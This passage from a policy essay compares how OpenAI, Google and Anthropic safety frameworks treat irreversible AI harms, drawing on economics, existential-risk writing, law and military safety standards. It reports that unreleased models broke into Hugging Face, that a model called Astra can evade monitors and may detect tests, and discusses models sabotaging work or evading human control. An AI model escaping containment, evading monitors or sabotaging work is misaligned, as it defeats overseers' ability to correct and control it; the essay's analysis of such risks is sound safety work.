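| Wait a year and learn nothing | 0 | 3 | 3 |

The withdrawable and irrevocable releases are equally dangerous in the first year. The withdrawable release is worth 6 more because withdrawal gives the developer a 10% chance of avoiding a second loss of 60. Publishing a model's weights at the start therefore makes sense only if the developer expects more than 6 units of extra benefit from doing so. The developer could also host the model for the first year and publish the weights only if the model proves harmless, which is worth 12 even without any extra benefit.

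A developer that overlooked the chance to learn would compare an irrevocable release now, worth 6, with the same release a year later, worth 3, and release at once. That is a mistake if tests can reveal the truth, because waiting is then worth 9. *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment* (Bernanke, 1980) gives the general rule that one should make an irreversible investment only when deferring it loses more value than the information from waiting adds. Here, deferring loses 3 and the information adds 6.

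If the truth can be learned only through release, the same rule favors release, even though it is irrevocable, because waiting still loses 3 and brings no information. In this example, delay helps only if somebody uses the time to learn something.

Real tests fall in between. If a test catches half of all harmful models and never raises a false alarm, waiting is worth 6, the same as an irrevocable release. If it catches 80%, waiting is worth 7.8. The developer could also start with a withdrawable release to a tenth of its users. If that revealed whether the model is harmful, the total would be 0.3 + 9 = 9.3. This is less than the 12 from a full withdrawable release, but the largest possible loss falls from 60 to 6. But a small release can easily miss a rare harm.

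The original result, that irreversibility favors caution, covers all-or-nothing choices such as whether to log a forest. It is less certain to hold when the decision maker can choose how much to develop and values each extra unit of benefit less than the one before. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* shows that it still holds in more cases than economists had generally recognized, but not when the decision maker is very unwilling to accept less in one period in exchange for more in another.

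### What the example leaves out

The figure of 12 is correct only if the developer is certain to withdraw a harmful model. If it is only 50% likely to do so, perhaps because important customers depend on the model, the withdrawable release is worth 9, which is no better than waiting for a perfect test.

The example also adds everyone's gains and losses together. Suppose the developer receives all the benefit but bears only a tenth of the harm, so it loses 6 a year from a harmful model instead of 60. To the developer, an irrevocable release is then worth 16.8 and a withdrawable one 17.4. The ability to withdraw is therefore worth only 0.6 to the developer, which decides whether to keep it, compared with 6 to society.

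A real developer also doesn't know that the chance of harm is 10%. Bostrom (2013) points out in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* that when an analysis finds a tiny risk, a possible error in the analysis may be the larger risk. Suppose a safety study puts the chance of a disaster at one in a million, but there is a one in 1,000 chance that the study has a serious flaw, and a 1% chance of disaster if it does. The possible flaw adds a risk of one in 100,000, ten times the original estimate.

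Most importantly, averaging gains and losses ignores that some losses are too large for any later gain to offset. If a good year yields 10, a society can make up a loss of 60 in six good years, but not if the loss leaves no later years. Suppose each new model has a 1% chance of causing a disaster that ends civilization, and otherwise yields 10. A developer that counts the disaster as −60 calculates an average gain of 9.3 per model and keeps releasing them. After 100 models, the chance that civilization still exists is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%.

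Assigning a larger loss to the disaster would help, but it is hard to say how large it should be. If the loss is infinite, any action with even a tiny chance of causing the disaster seems forbidden. Waiting may be forbidden too, since a delay could also have a tiny chance of leading to disaster. We could then compare actions only by how likely each is to cause the disaster.

### Harms that leave nobody to recover

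Bostrom's *Existential Risks*, published in 2002, distinguishes endurable harms from terminal ones at three scales. People can recover from an endurable harm or cope with it. A terminal harm kills them or permanently cripples them so badly that they can no longer live anything like the life they wanted.

| Victims | Endurable | Terminal |
|---|---|---|
| One person | A stolen car | Death |
| A country or group | A recession | Genocide |
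| All of humanity | A thinner ozone layer | An existential catastrophe, such as extinction |

The same event can be endurable at one scale and terminal at another. Bostrom wrote that humanity could eventually recover from ten years of rule by a Nazi-style regime, but many individuals and persecuted groups could not. His 2013 paper replaces these two levels of severity with three: imperceptible, endurable and crushing. A crushing harm is a death or a permanent and drastic loss of quality of life, so one person's death is as severe for that person as extinction is for each person it kills. Extinction is worse because it affects more people, including everyone who would have lived later.

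Bostrom argued that the usual way of managing risk, "see what happens, limit damages, and learn from experience", cannot work for existential catastrophes. In the economic example, being able to withdraw a release is valuable because the developer can act in the second year on what it learned in the first. After an existential catastrophe, the developer would have no second year in which to act.

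For decisions on this scale, Bostrom proposed maxipok, the rule of maximizing the probability of avoiding an existential catastrophe. His argument rests on how many people could live in the future. If Earth stays habitable for another billion years and supports a billion people at a time, at least 10¹⁶ more people could live on it. Reducing the risk of extinction by one millionth of a percentage point (10⁻⁸) would then save at least 100 million lives on average.

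This calculation counts a possible future life as much as a present one, which many people would reject. It also makes decisions very sensitive to guesses about tiny probabilities. Someone who believed a project cut the risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point could use the estimate to justify millions of certain deaths today. Bostrom calls maxipok a rule of thumb and accepts that there are other moral aims. The rule offers little help with harms that are permanent for their victims but do not threaten humanity.

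### What "irreversible" means

Sunstein examined the idea in *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006) and developed it in the 2008 paper. Sunstein's *Irreversibility* (2010) also considers its role in medicine and public health. Calling a harm irreversible may mean that it takes away future choices, which is the economists' concern. Spending on an advertising campaign is irreversible in this sense, because the company can't get the money back to use for something else.

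They may instead mean that the harm destroys something with no real substitute. If a species of tiger dies out, a payment equal to what people would have spent to save it doesn't replace it. Sunstein argues that even generous compensation can fail to make up for such a loss. He doesn't claim that tigers are infinitely valuable, since people routinely make trade-offs about such things. His *Irreparability as Irreversibility* (2018) adds cases in which outsiders may never know whether a remedy is enough.

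Sunstein raises an objection to both meanings. Time runs in one direction, so every choice permanently rules something out. If Jones plays tennis this afternoon instead of working, those working hours are gone for good. A developer that delays a useful model for a year permanently loses that year's benefits. A rule against irreversible losses would therefore forbid both releasing the model and delaying it.

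One reply is that reversibility is a matter of degree. People who worry about irreversible harm mean large, lasting changes for the worse that would be very expensive or impossible to repair. The loss of a wisdom tooth is permanent but too minor to need a special principle. On this view, permanence makes a serious harm more serious but isn't enough to make a trivial harm important.

Another reply follows from Arrow and Fisher's argument. Every choice closes some options, but some choices close many more than others. A year's delay may cause permanent losses, but the developer can still release the model afterward. Once it publishes the weights, it can never withdraw them.

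This second reply is weaker when delay also does permanent harm. If the model would have helped doctors save lives, some patients may die during the extra year of testing. Sunstein finds a similar problem in climate policy. Cutting emissions takes investments that nobody can recover, and it may increase the use of nuclear power, which has lasting risks. Since irreversibility alone can't settle a decision when both choices would cause permanent losses, Sunstein proposes comparing how large and how likely those losses are on each side. On that basis, he still favors greater investment in cutting emissions in the 2008 paper.

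Flexibility can also be a disadvantage. Ulysses had his crew tie him to the mast because he knew he would want to steer toward the Sirens. Sunstein calls the benefit of such a restriction precommitment value. A company that keeps every option open can respond to new evidence, but it can also drop a safety rule when a competitor gets ahead. Outsiders often find it hard to tell whether the company is responding to evidence or to competition.

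### Irreparable harm in court

Lawmakers and judges have used the idea of irreversible harm for decades. The 1992 Rio Declaration states that where there are "threats of serious or irreversible damage", governments should not use scientific uncertainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures. Read literally, the "or" would include trivial but permanent harm. OpenAI's test for a Tracked Category avoids this problem because a harm must be severe as well as "instantaneous or irremediable".

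American judges can grant a preliminary injunction, an order that can stop a project until the court decides the case. The person asking for one must show that they are likely to suffer irreparable harm without it. For many years, some appeals courts presumed that environmental harm was irreparable. The Supreme Court held in 1982 that even the Navy's failure to get an environmental permit for weapons training did not automatically require an injunction. In 1987 it rejected the presumption of irreparable harm.

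The Court told judges to weigh the harm on both sides. It also said that environmental damage is often permanent and that money can seldom make up for it, so the balance will usually favor an injunction if the damage is likely. Even the appeals courts that used the presumption had made an exception where an injunction would cause irreparable environmental harm. For example, stopping work on a logging road could keep crews from removing diseased trees and let the disease spread.

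In a 1989 case under the National Environmental Policy Act, Stephen Breyer, then an appeals court judge, described a different way a choice becomes irreversible. The act requires federal agencies to study a project's environmental effects before they commit to it. Breyer reasoned that officials are less likely to abandon a nearly complete project than one they have just begun. If the study arrives late, they may read it and carry on anyway, even though they could still stop.

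Breyer's point applies to any release that a company could withdraw but probably won't. An injunction keeps the decision open until the information is available. Sunstein suggests granting one in these cases when the risk to the environment is serious and the delay is not too burdensome.

### Two rules that name reversibility

The US military uses reversibility to rank hazards. The Department of Defense's safety standard, *System Safety* (MIL-STD-882E, 2012), covers a system such as an aircraft from design to disposal. The table shows the standard's severity categories. A hazard belongs in a category if it could cause any one of the results listed there.

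| Category | People | Environment | Money lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Death or permanent total disability | Irreversible significant impact | $10 million or more |
| Critical | Permanent partial disability, or injuries or illness that may put at least three people in the hospital | Reversible significant impact | $1 million to $10 million |
| Marginal | Injury or illness that costs at least one working day | Reversible moderate impact | $100,000 to $1 million |
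| Negligible | Injury or illness that costs no working days | Minimal impact | Less than $100,000 |

Two significant environmental impacts can fall into different categories if only one is reversible. Permanence also matters for injuries, so a permanent disability ranks above an injury that keeps someone off work for a week. Financial losses rank by amount alone. This is reasonable because money can replace lost money, although it overlooks a business that goes bankrupt while it waits to be paid.

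A catastrophic rating doesn't automatically stop a project. Engineers combine a hazard's severity with its probability to get an overall risk level. A significant environmental impact with a "remote" probability is a "serious" risk if it is irreversible and a "medium" risk if it is reversible. If the probability is "frequent", the risk is "high" in both cases. An official with enough authority can then accept the remaining risk.

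The military standard counts one death as catastrophic, whereas OpenAI's severity floor is thousands of deaths or grave injuries. The two differ partly because they serve different purposes. Engineers use the military categories to sort every hazard in a system, and can accept a catastrophic one if it is improbable enough. OpenAI uses its floor to select the few dangers that get a threshold. Still, the standard shows that an organization can give a single death its highest severity rating without halting all its work.

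The EU's Code of Practice uses reversibility in deciding which risks a developer must manage. Companies that sign the code first list the risks that their model might create, then examine the nature of each one to decide whether it is systemic. The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) gives six characteristics that make this more likely:

- The risk grows with the model's capabilities.
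- It grows with the number of people the model reaches.
- It can develop faster than anyone can respond.
- It can set off other risks or a chain of further harm.
- Its effects are permanent, or would take extraordinary effort to repair.
- A few people or events can cause disproportionate harm.

The code treats reversibility as a matter of degree, since a harm can count even if repair is possible in principle. Both the code and OpenAI's test treat speed as a separate characteristic, but OpenAI requires a harm to be either fast or irremediable, while under the code speed and irreversibility are only two of six characteristics that contribute to the judgment. A developer could identify a slow, reversible risk as systemic because the model reaches so many people. The code doesn't assign weights to the characteristics, so two companies could reach different conclusions about the same risk.

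### Four questions about any harm

These approaches suggest four questions to ask about a harm that an AI system might cause:

1. Can anyone undo the harm or make up for it?
2. How much would that cost, and how long would it take?
3. Who would recover, and who would not?
4. Can the developer find the cause without releasing the model?

A burst dam is a familiar example of harm that can be only partly reversed. Builders can replace the houses but cannot bring back the people who drowned. Rebuilding may take years, and a shopkeeper compensated in the fifth year may have gone out of business in the first. The country would recover even if the valley never did. Within the valley, families with insurance would recover sooner than those without it.

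Engineers can find some faults in a dam by testing the concrete before filling the reservoir. Other faults appear only under the weight of the water, so engineers fill the reservoir slowly, check the dam at each stage, and keep the ability to lower the water. The equivalent for an AI model is a small release that the developer can withdraw.

The questions about repair, cost and victims help measure how bad a harm would be, and the question about finding the cause helps decide whether waiting would do any good. The table combines them in simplified form.

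| | Tests can find the cause | Only use can reveal the cause |
|---|---|---|
| People can repair the harm quickly and cheaply | Test first if testing costs less than the repairs it would prevent | Release, monitor and repair |
| Nobody can repair the harm | Wait for the tests | Release on a small scale, or not at all if a single case would be intolerable |

Cases are hardest when nobody can repair the harm and only use can reveal its cause. In the worked example, an irrevocable release was better than waiting under those conditions, but only because the possible loss was limited to 60 a year. If the loss were 200 a year, the irrevocable release would be worth 2 × (9 − 20) = −22. Even a withdrawable release to all users would be worth −2, which is worse than never releasing the model. A withdrawable release to a tenth of users would still be worth 0.1 × (9 − 20) + 9 = 7.9, if it was enough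 to reveal the truth.

The developer can also use a delay to build a test that doesn't exist yet. With the original loss of 60, waiting is worth 9 if the work produces a perfect test within the year and 3 if it doesn't. Waiting is therefore worth more than an irrevocable release, which is worth 6, if the chance of success is above 50%.

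## Whether the frameworks' lines follow reversibility

The frameworks rank many cyberattacks above the leak of a medical record, even though engineers can restore a power station's computers after an attack and nobody can make a leaked record private again. Companies therefore don't set their thresholds by reversibility alone.

The table compares ten harms. For a serious case of each, it gives rough answers to the four questions about repair, cost, victims and testing, then shows how each company treats the harm. "Outside" means that the company relies on usage rules, ordinary tests and monitoring instead of its framework.

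| Harm | Can anyone undo it? | Cost and time of repair | Who does not recover | Can tests find the cause before release? | OpenAI | Google | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pandemic weapon | No | No remedy for deaths | The dead, perhaps whole societies | Mostly | Thresholds | Thresholds | Thresholds |
| Infrastructure cyberattack | Mostly | Days to months, often very expensive | People who die during an outage | Mostly | Thresholds | Threshold | No threshold |
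| Theft of model weights | No | Nobody can recall a copy | Victims of later misuse | Yes, by attacking the company's own security | Security rules | Security rules | Security rules |
| Runaway AI research | Perhaps not | Unknown | Possibly everyone | Partly, through internal use | Thresholds | Thresholds | Threshold |
| Sabotage by a model | Only if someone notices | Weeks to years of checking and retraining | Possibly everyone | Partly, since a model may hide it | Research Categories | Lower threshold (TCL) | Threshold |
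| Mass manipulation | Partly | Months to years | People hurt by what the deceived did | Partly | Outside | Exploratory threshold | Outside |
| Suicide after chatbot use | No | No remedy | The person and the family | Partly, with long test conversations | Outside | Outside | Outside |
| Leaked private data | Rarely | Minutes for a password, never for a diagnosis | People whose secrets spread | Partly | Outside | Outside | Outside |
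| Sexual deepfakes | Rarely | Days to remove one copy, but others spread | The person shown | Mostly | Outside | Outside | Outside |
| Biased decisions | Often | Weeks to years of appeals | People who lost a home or career meanwhile | Mostly, for groups the company tests | Outside | Outside | Outside |

Of the ten harms, only cyberattacks and biased decisions are usually repairable. At least two of the three frameworks have a threshold or security rule for each of the first five harms, and at most one does for each of the last five. A rule that set thresholds only for harms that are hard to undo would therefore agree with most of the frameworks on five of the ten, which is no better than chance.

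The frameworks' lines follow reversibility most closely for biology and for loss of control over AI. Nobody can recall a pathogen once it spreads, and tests can reveal much of the danger in advance, so it makes sense to wait for the tests. Google says a model's weights need protection partly because defenses against some of these weapons are hard to build. But it recommends no more security for these weapons risks than for cyberattacks, because the groups that would gain most from a model's help are unlikely to be able to steal the model.

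For automated AI research, Google recommends stronger security partly because a theft could affect society's ability to govern powerful AI, with "long-lasting consequences". Anthropic includes irreversibility in its sabotage threshold. OpenAI's framework follows reversibility less closely, since it leaves sabotage in the Research Categories. OpenAI's separate governance framework has three tiers for loss of control, most of them provisional. A model in the middle tier can reliably evade detection, even by monitors that read its reasoning. In the top tier, monitoring can no longer rule out that the model is evading human control. OpenAI considers the tiers when deciding whether a risk is acceptable, but lists no specific safeguard for any of them.

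### Damage that people can often repair

Much of the damage from cyberattacks is repairable. Companies can restore files from backups, replace computers and fix the flaw that let the attacker in. Google relies on this when it sets its security level for models with strong hacking skills. It expects automated defenses and changes in people's behavior to limit the damage if someone steals such a model, so it thinks even stronger security would probably not justify the harm to innovation.

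The best argument for having a cyber threshold anyway is that repair time depends on how much breaks at once. Suppose a country has 500 repair crews, and each can restore one site a week. They could repair 50 attacked sites within a week, but 50,000 would take them 100 weeks, and some towns would wait nearly two years for clean water or a working hospital. OpenAI's High threshold addresses this change in scale by covering models that remove the bottlenecks on the number of attacks.

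This defense is strong for attacks that could overwhelm repair crews, but weaker for the many smaller attacks that the same safeguards block. The safeguards can also slow repairs. If restrictions on a model halved the number of damaged sites to 25,000 but halved the crews' speed too, repairs would still take 100 weeks. OpenAI warned that Astra's safeguards might interrupt legitimate work, including tasks that have little to do with cybersecurity or that run for a long time.

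Reversibility is therefore a reason both to keep the threshold and to give vetted defenders early access, as OpenAI plans to do. OpenAI is also concerned that models could hack past OpenAI's monitoring, which is a reason for the threshold whether or not the damage can be repaired.

Anthropic doesn't justify its lack of a cyber threshold by saying that cyber damage can be repaired. Its decision to withhold Mythos Preview from the public suggests that it doesn't regard such damage as easy to repair.

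### Permanent harm below the severity floor

Suicide, leaked data and sexual deepfakes can do permanent harm to one person at a time, but no framework has a threshold for any of them.

How permanent a leak is depends on what leaks. A bank can replace a card number in days, which isn't possible for a diagnosis. A deepfake is hard to remove because people copy it. If websites delete 95% of 1,000 copies within a day, anyone who has one of the remaining 50 can post it again, so the person shown can never be sure it is gone.

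The companies can fairly reply that a harm's permanence alone shouldn't decide where they draw the line. Almost any product with a billion users contributes to some deaths, and so does withholding a product that helps people find medical care. A company that refused to release any model that might contribute to a single death could not release a chatbot. A threshold of thousands of deaths avoids this problem and keeps the list of dangers short enough to review carefully.

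The companies' reply is a strong argument against demanding zero harm, but a company replacing one chatbot with another can compare which does more permanent harm, as OpenAI could have done before its August 2026 update of GPT-5.6 Sol. If it delays the new one, users keep the old one and lose only the improvements. The reply is stronger for a product with no predecessor, because a delay then deprives people of the whole benefit.

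OpenAI's floor marks a very large harm, which is reasonable to prioritize, but not one from which a society cannot recover. A country of 100 million people that loses 2,000 of them in an attack will survive as a country. Those deaths are permanent, but so is a death by suicide. Anthropic's examples of catastrophic risk, such as existential threats, come closer to harm that a society could not recover from.

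### Slow harms that weaken their own remedies

Mass manipulation, emotional dependence and concentration of power usually develop slowly, so people should have time to notice and respond. Google uses this argument to limit the security it recommends for manipulation. OpenAI lists harmful manipulation as a systemic risk in its governance framework but gives it no tiers, because it thinks monitoring after release may work better than testing before release. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wants persuasion back in the Preparedness Framework, but he accepts that harms people can deal with after they start are good candidates to leave out.

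He objects that persuasion might not stay in that group, because the people who would have to stop it could be persuaded not to. OpenAI's 2023 framework had a Critical level for a model that could convince almost anyone to act on a belief against their natural interest. Such a model could persuade the journalists, judges, officials and voters who defend a society against propaganda.

The argument that persuasion works slowly enough for people to respond is still fairly good for the persuasion that companies deal with now. OpenAI can close the accounts behind an influence operation, and reporters can expose it. The argument fails at the old Critical level, because extra time helps only people who still want to resist. This is a reason to set a threshold at that extreme level, which would place no burden on models far below it.

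Emotional dependence shows another way in which a slow harm can mislead a company. Suppose 100,000 people become dependent on a chatbot each month, and a fixed share of all dependent users recovers each month. The number of dependent users is then:

```
new cases per month ÷ recovery rate × (1 − (1 − recovery rate)^months)
```

| Share who recover each month | Dependent after 1 year | Dependent after 10 years |
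|---|---|---|
| 10% | 718,000 | 1 million |
| 1% | 1.14 million | 7 million |

The two cases look fairly similar after a year, but after ten years the harm that is harder to reverse affects seven times as many people, even though the number of new cases never changed. A company therefore has to measure how fast people recover as well as how many become dependent. OpenAI's published estimate of emotional attachment is the share of users affected in a given week, so readers can't tell from it whether they are the same people as the week before.

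Anthropic's framework comes closest to setting a threshold for concentration of power. Its automated research threshold covers fields where fast progress could rapidly upset the global balance of power, such as energy, robotics, weapons development and AI itself. For now, Anthropic tests only AI research, which is easier to assess and probably suits current models better. The threshold would not cover a company or government that gained a little more control each year through ordinary products.

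A release threshold would be a poor tool against that slower process, because no single model causes it. Competition law and elections are better tools, as long as regulators and voters can still act independently. But whoever gains power can use that power to influence regulators and voters, so waiting makes the correction harder. The companies' frameworks don't define a point at which such a slow harm would require a response.

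### What best explains the lines

The next table compares seven explanations for where the frameworks draw their lines. An explanation sorts a harm correctly if it predicts a threshold or security rule where at least two frameworks have one, or predicts none where fewer than two do.

| Explanation: companies set thresholds for harms that... | Correct out of ten | Main failures |
|---|---|---|
| could be extremely large | 9 | Manipulation |
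| threaten national security | 9 | Manipulation |
| AI makes new in kind, scale or cost | 8 | Manipulation, deepfakes |
| they can restrict at little cost to users or research | 7 | Cyberattacks, AI research, deepfakes |
| are hard to undo | 5 | Cyberattacks, manipulation, all three permanent individual harms |
| they can measure | 5 | Sabotage, suicide, leaks, deepfakes, bias |
| investigators can trace to one model | 5 | Sabotage, suicide, leaks, deepfakes, bias |

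The scores depend on rough judgments about only ten harms, and someone could argue, for example, that companies can't really measure runaway AI research. A difference of one or two therefore means little, but the gap between the top and bottom of the table is wide enough to matter.

Measurability and traceability explain the frameworks' lines poorly, for similar reasons. OpenAI can test how a chatbot responds to a suicidal user, and a saved conversation can link a death to a particular model more clearly than any evidence can link a model to sabotage that nobody noticed. Yet two frameworks set thresholds for sabotage, and none sets one for suicide. The cost of delay explains the lines somewhat better, but it doesn't explain why OpenAI would halt development of a model that could automate AI research, which is about the most expensive project it could stop.

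Size is probably the best single explanation, partly because OpenAI and Anthropic give it as their reason. National security fits the list equally well, because the largest harms on it are also mostly matters for governments and armies. Unlike size, national security explains why the frameworks have thresholds for attacks but not for bad medical advice that kills as many people over several years. But a spy who used a model to steal one government document would threaten national security without coming near any threshold.

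Neither explanation accounts for why OpenAI and Anthropic have no nuclear threshold, since nuclear weapons are as large a danger and as much a matter of national security as anything on the list. OpenAI seems to require that a harm be measurable as well as large, so a large harm can be left off its list if it can't be measured.

Reversibility may also play a secondary role. Of the six harms in the main table that could be extremely large, four are the hardest to undo: pandemic weapons, weight theft, runaway AI research and sabotage. On average, 2.75 frameworks have a threshold or security rule for each of these, compared with 1.5 for cyberattacks and manipulation, which people can at least partly undo. Six harms are too few to prove anything, but Google's security levels follow a similar order. Google recommends its highest level where there might be no effective defense against a thief who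 used a stolen model to develop much more powerful ones.

Sources also disagree somewhat about whether reversibility decided the best-known exclusion, that of persuasion. OpenAI's wording suggests that persuasion failed the severity test. Mowshowitz could find only one technical ground for excluding it, the requirement that a harm be "instantaneous or irremediable". When he asked o3, an OpenAI model, about this requirement, it replied that the rule looked "engineered rather than principled". He thought that was partly unfair, since the rule has a sensible purpose. If he is right about the ground, reversibility did decide one important case, but the decision rested on an assumption about persuasion that may not hold for stronger models.

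### When the point of no return comes before release

A check at release is too late if the irreversible step has already happened inside the company. For example, unreleased models broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI responded by stopping its frontier models from running in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It has since designed its networks so that one breach shouldn't be enough for a model to reach the internet, and it moved safety and alignment work to the new environments first.

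For Astra and similar models, OpenAI also added a "blocking alignment evaluation process before internal use". This works like a release condition for the company's own staff and is the most direct response so far to irreversible sabotage. But a pass is harder to trust when a model may detect the test and, like Astra, can evade monitors when told to.

These measures go further than version 2 of the Preparedness Framework, which has two gaps before release. One concerns the theft of a model's weights, which can happen as soon as they exist, before the company has finished testing them. OpenAI promises to start work on safeguards when a model seems likely to cross a threshold, but the model could be stolen before they are in place. Suppose a company needs six months of training and testing to establish that a model is dangerous. If the risk of theft is 0.5% a month under ordinary security and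 0.1% under stronger security, waiting for the result before strengthening security raises the total risk over those six months from 0.6% to about 3%. Mowshowitz argues for having the controls ready before there is a model to steal.

The other gap concerns AI research. One of OpenAI's two tests for Critical self-improvement is a fivefold speed-up that lasts for several months, for example to one generation of models every four weeks. Over three months at that pace, the company would go through about three generations before it could confirm that it had crossed the threshold, and by then a halt might come too late. Mowshowitz puts the number of generations at four or more, because each new model would help to build the next.

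OpenAI can avoid this problem if it uses its other test to recognize a superhuman AI researcher early enough, with the speed-based measure only as a backup. It would then depend heavily on one judgment about an ability nobody has seen before. Mowshowitz also finds it odd that OpenAI requires safeguards against misalignment at High only for cybersecurity, when a model that helps train its successors could also do lasting damage from inside the company.

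Google's deployment safeguards don't cover further development, and Anthropic's analyses of internal models inform outsiders but may appear too late to prevent sabotage. OpenAI's framework has the best rule of the three for risks that become irreversible early, because its Critical level applies during development. The rule's main weaknesses are that it applies only at a very high level of ability and that OpenAI has never published the standard for lifting the halt on development.

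Even a well-designed rule covers only dangers that someone has identified. OpenAI's first framework treated "unknown unknowns" as a separate concern. Under version 2, the company plans to revise its categories when it learns of a new danger, which works if people can recover from the first case.

### Three changes and what they would cost

A company could rate reversibility separately from severity. For every serious harm, it would state who could repair it, how much that would cost and how long it would take. It would also have to cite a case in which someone had repaired a similar harm on a similar scale, or else treat the harm as permanent.

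For cyberattacks, the company could cite past recoveries but would also have to show that repair crews could handle many more attacks at once. For manipulation, it would no longer be enough to say that "society will adapt". A permanent harm below the severity floor would get a review before release, but not automatically a capability threshold.

The extra reviews would cause some delays. Suppose the rating adds four harms to the review of each release, each with a 5% chance of raising a false alarm that takes two weeks to resolve. If the errors are independent and staff can work on several alarms at once, about 19% of releases (1 − 0.95⁴) would be two weeks late, an average delay of 2.6 days per release. That would matter little for a major model but be noticeable for monthly updates. Companies would also be tempted to call harms repairable, so an outside reviewer should check the ratings.

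Companies could also publish minimum safety scores for the worst permanent harms to individuals, and set them before seeing the test results. A chatbot that scored below the minimum for self-harm or data leaks would not replace the current one, and the same rule would apply to image models for sexual deepfakes.

Repeating failed tests would limit false alarms to about 1 release in 130, assuming three tests with a 5% error rate each. But it would also let more bad models through. If a test catches a worse model 80% of the time, it would catch it twice in a row only 64% of the time. Using more test conversations would be better than repeating a small test, though it would take longer.

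A model should also have to pass a test on harmless requests, to discourage excessive refusals. The two goals are compatible, since OpenAI found that Astra handled unsafe requests better than its predecessor while refusing fewer harmless ones. The rule would need an exception for urgent updates that fix a more serious fault in the current model, and the company should have to explain itself publicly whenever it uses this exception.

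The last change would apply safeguards earlier. From the start of training, a company would treat each new frontier model as though it had crossed the thresholds for weight theft, sabotage and AI research, and would relax the safeguards only after tests showed they were unnecessary. OpenAI already does part of this by requiring monitoring during training. Anthropic writes in its policy that earlier thresholds with less demanding safeguards might be sensible for automated research, which would be a milder change.

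This would be the most expensive of the three changes. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) describes containment as a growing cost of frontier development, and OpenAI has acknowledged that its new security standards delayed research. Suppose monitoring and isolation add 20% to the cost of every training run, and one run in ten produces a model that needs them. Ten runs would then cost as much as twelve without safeguards, and nine-tenths of the extra spending would go to models that didn't need it. The policy would still be worth its cost if leaving the one dangerous model unprotected would cause an average loss greater than the price of two training runs. That is a low threshold for stolen weights or undetected sabotage, but the company would pay for the safeguards while most of the loss would fall on people outside it.
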